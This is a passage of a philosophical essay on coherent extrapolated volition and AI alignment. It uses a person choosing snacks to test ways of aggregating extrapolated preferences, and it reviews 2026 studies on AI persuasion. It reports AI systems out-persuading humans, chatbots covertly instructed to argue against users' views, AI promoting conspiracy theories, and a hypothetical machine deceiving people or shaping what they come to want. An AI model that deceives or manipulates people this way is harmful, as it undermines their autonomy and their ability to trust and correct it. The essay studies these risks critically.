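Both versions of Eva learn the same facts and think equally fast. If the Mars bar contains something she is allergic to, both will choose the apple, wherever the machine started. But suppose the facts don't settle the question, and Eva's idea of the person she wishes to be also depends on how hungry she is. After lunch she would like to be more disciplined. In the late afternoon she would like to be someone who enjoys food without fussing about it. As each version grows into the person she wished to be, she becomes surer of her choice, and what began as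 a difference in hunger becomes a difference in character. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can increase spread as well as reduce it.

Suppose the two versions score four snacks out of ten as follows.

| | Extrapolated from hungry | Extrapolated from full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars bar | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Muesli bar | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Apple | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Stale bun | 1 | 1 | 1 |

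The machine could choose one version of Eva. Many people would pick the one that starts after lunch, because Eva is calmer then, but someone who has just eaten may also forget how good a Mars bar tastes to a hungry person. The machine could ask Eva which version should count, but it would then have to decide when to ask her. Yudkowsky sees that you can't define wisdom by asking what you would call wise if you were wiser, so he has the extrapolation start from "the foothills of your current self". But Eva's current self at one o'clock is different from her current self at five, so the machine would still have to choose between them.

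Averaging gives Eva the muesli bar, which is neither version's favourite but may be a decent compromise. But the apple wins if the hungry version gets less than a quarter of the weight, and the Mars bar wins if that version gets more than five-sevenths. If the weights depended on how many hours a day Eva was hungry, her employer could change what she "would want" by moving her lunch break. Averaging also assumes that a score of 7 means the same to both versions.

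If the machine acts only where the two versions agree, it can rule out giving Eva the stale bun. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would give the same result without any extrapolation. This policy is the safest of the three and the closest to Yudkowsky's own rule, but it doesn't settle the choice between the other snacks.

Yudkowsky could reply that he wants to extrapolate the wishes of a whole population. A machine that can't predict what Eva wants might still predict with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something. With billions of people, some are always hungry and others full, so the effects of hunger should largely cancel out.

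This is a good reply when the influences differ from person to person, but it doesn't work for an influence that affects everyone. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, for example, people's choices depended on whether the question was worded in terms of lives saved or deaths. Asking a billion people would measure this effect more precisely but wouldn't show which wording to use. People who had seen both wordings might settle on one answer, but the experiments on the Allais gambles suggest that some would keep both answers.

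### Does extrapolation need an inner rational agent?

A machine can predict what Eva would come to want by running a model of her forward, without assuming that she already has consistent preferences, which is the assumption Infante and colleagues object to. A teacher can likewise expect a pupil to grow fond of Latin without thinking that the pupil secretly loves it now. Yudkowsky also accepts that the answer might be "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want' in this sense". The psychological objection is therefore weaker against him than against an economist who treats every reversal as a departure from some true preference.

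*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help us discover, and describes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the most perfect form of that idea. The criticism fits some of his hopes, such as that extrapolation will seek out "the light in human nature". It fits his procedure less well, because he thinks it unlikely that a single grand theory of morality is waiting to be found, and expects people to reach an answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

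Giving up the hidden agent creates a problem, though. If Eva had preferred the apple all along, that would be a reason to give it to her. But if she would come to prefer it only after fifty years of simulated growth, the machine needs some other reason to treat the preference as hers. Thoma raised the same problem about hypothetical preferences in economics.

Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should stand. Yudkowsky would let a machine go further, because people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in one another's lives. But he would want a reason he could understand before handing the world over to wishes he couldn't understand. This requirement makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also limits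 how much of the extrapolation anyone could use.

The objection about indeterminacy still holds. The fact that Eva would end up with definite preferences doesn't show that only one set of preferences could have developed from her present attitudes. To infer that it does would be another case of Thoma's precision fallacy. The people she might become can't settle the matter either, because each would approve of the process that produced her, whether it made her disciplined or easygoing. The designers could ask which process Eva would choose after ideal reflection, but they would first have to decide which process of reflection is ideal.

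Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect people to agree. Many disagreements rest on mistakes about facts, which more knowledge would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He gives Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples of such people. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* thinks instead that people's wishes about who to be differ widely because reality does little to constrain them, so coherence gets harder the further you extrapolate.

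Both could be right, but under different conditions. People who disagree about whether a medicine works should come closer to agreeing as they learn more. But becoming the people they wish to be could drive them apart if one wants to be more devout and another more independent. The commenter would first make people's wishes coherent and then extrapolate from them. For Eva, this would mean resolving her conflict between the apple and the Mars bar before she had learned anything new.

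### Why not write the values down?

The best argument for extrapolation is that the alternatives may be worse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the Ancient Greeks building an extremely capable AI. If they had written their own values into it, they would have doomed later generations to live by them. We might make the same mistake by giving a machine our present definition of "liberal democratic values", which we would probably want to change after more discussion. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

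He would therefore give the machine a way to find out what to value, rather than a list of values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts this as an early version of indirect normativity, an idea it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the paper proposes to support people's flourishing now, through many AI systems and organisations with different aims, and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

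*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that AI shouldn't simply follow the preferences people reveal, but objects that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down". That method still defines correctness by what people would want, so nobody can check anything until the whole extrapolation is finished. The paper would begin with a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Extrapolation already implies accuracy and competence, since it imagines people who know more and think better. Honesty is an addition, because without it a machine would deceive us whenever it decided that our idealised selves would approve of a kindly deception. Above the floor, the paper leaves room for people to have different values.

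An honest machine would have to tell Eva the truth about both snacks, and anyone could check whether it had, which is a considerable advantage over guessing what she will want in fifty years. It still couldn't determine which snack to order, though it may not need to. Lawfulness is harder to defend as part of the floor. Ancient Greek law allowed slavery, and an AI that always obeyed it would have made slavery harder to abolish.

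### Can later approval vindicate the machine?

Someone could check the result before the machine acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no. He hesitates because people from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including things most Americans now approve of, such as interracial marriage. With a veto, they might have prevented moral progress.

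Asking people in the future whether they are glad of what an AI did is not a reliable test, because the AI will have helped to make them who they are. Mary would have approved of either health plan once she was in it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment only as satisfying the preferences people express gives no way to distinguish a system that respects them from one that succeeds "by shaping what humans come to want".

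How serious this problem is depends partly on how well AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in typed conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and stood to win cash prizes. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

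The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than humans because they made more claims. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to a human's speed and message length, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a worry for relying on a person's judgement after a machine has told her everything relevant, since she may be responding to the quantity of claims. An extrapolated version of her could at least think fast enough to check them.

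When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Approval right after a conversation is therefore poor evidence of what someone will think next year. But the people in the study had talked to the AI only once or a few times. An assistant that helps someone every day could keep renewing its influence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and, after four weeks, secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert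 arguments had little chance to work, because 40 percent of the users assigned to them never had a conversation in which the policy came up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the outside world.

These results are reassuring about chatbots that bring politics into conversations about other things, but less so about choice engines. Someone who asks an engine what to have for lunch has already raised the subject on which it might be slanted. In a smaller experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a favourable account of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted adviser can apparently influence people more when they come to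 it for advice on the topic it slants.

People may also like an AI that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard arguments against it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, and instructing the AI to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

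Later approval can still be some evidence if it lasts after the conversations stop and after the person hears the other side. It is weaker evidence if people whom the machine had led in the opposite direction would approve just as much, as would be the case with Mary's health plan. Approval would be much better evidence if nearly everyone who went one way were glad and nearly everyone who went the other way regretted it.

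*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests a further test. It distinguishes satisfying an AI-induced preference from the flourishing that comes with a commitment someone has thought about, endorses and can still revise. It warns that an AI could pursue a person's stated goal while gradually making that goal harder for her to change. It is easier to check whether Eva can still change her mind than whether she truly wants the apple.

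Yudkowsky would limit the machine's influence in another way, by keeping it silent. He thinks a machine that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophy. Silence would prevent the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But people would have no explanation to examine, and the machine would still shape them through whatever it changed in their lives.

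### Standards for an assistant

Some researchers would give AI a different target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people's preferences as an adequate account of their values and aims to make AI satisfy them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. When a person's preferences conflict, it isn't clear what matching them would mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

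Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think AI should take preferences into account. A program with a narrow task can learn what someone wants in that setting, as long as the person is willing to trade the relevant considerations off against one another. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. People already judge human professionals this way. A good librarian finds the books a reader asks for, mentions others that might help and keeps the reader's borrowing private. The librarian doesn't need a theory of the reader's true preferences to do this.

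An assistant that ordered Eva's snacks could follow similar standards. It would list all the snacks, answer questions honestly, refuse payment from the makers of Mars bars, and remind her of her plans if she had asked it to. She could complain if it broke any of these standards, even if she had no settled preference between the snacks.

The people negotiating the standards will have context-dependent opinions too, like the townspeople who vote to protect small shops and then drive to the hypermarket. "A good assistant" can't be an entirely neutral idea either, because people who disagree about what is good for Eva may also disagree about whether a good assistant would mention her weight. But they only have to agree on how the assistant should treat her, which is probably easier than agreeing on what she should eat.

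*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI ask people questions that help them think, rather than steering them towards a choice. This suits someone like Carla, who takes whatever catches her eye and might enjoy working out what she cares about. But questions can also steer people, as Savage's question to himself about the Allais gambles may have done. An assistant could reduce this steering by asking about the same choice in more than one way and showing the person where her answers differ.

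### Keeping options open

When the extrapolations disagree, the machine could leave people able to choose. Yudkowsky recommends this where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, and Sugden's opportunity criterion implies something similar for the cafeteria. An assistant could have both an apple and a Mars bar delivered and let Eva take whichever she wants at the time. It wouldn't need to know which version of her was right, and misjudging her would do little damage.

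An AI can't always keep a person's options open. If it advises the unconscious patient's doctor, it has to help decide whether to operate, and waiting is also a decision. Even giving Eva both snacks favors one of her preferences over another. When she is full, she may ask the assistant to order only the apple so that the Mars bar can't tempt her later. The assistant then has to override either that request or what she will want when she is hungry.

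The gambling sites' panic button suggests a compromise. The assistant could let Eva rule out Mars bars for a fixed period, say a week, and refuse to change the order until it ended. Then it would ask her again, sometimes before lunch and sometimes after. Somebody would still have to decide how long the period should be and whether a hungry Eva could cancel it early, but she could see the rule, argue with it and ask for a different one.
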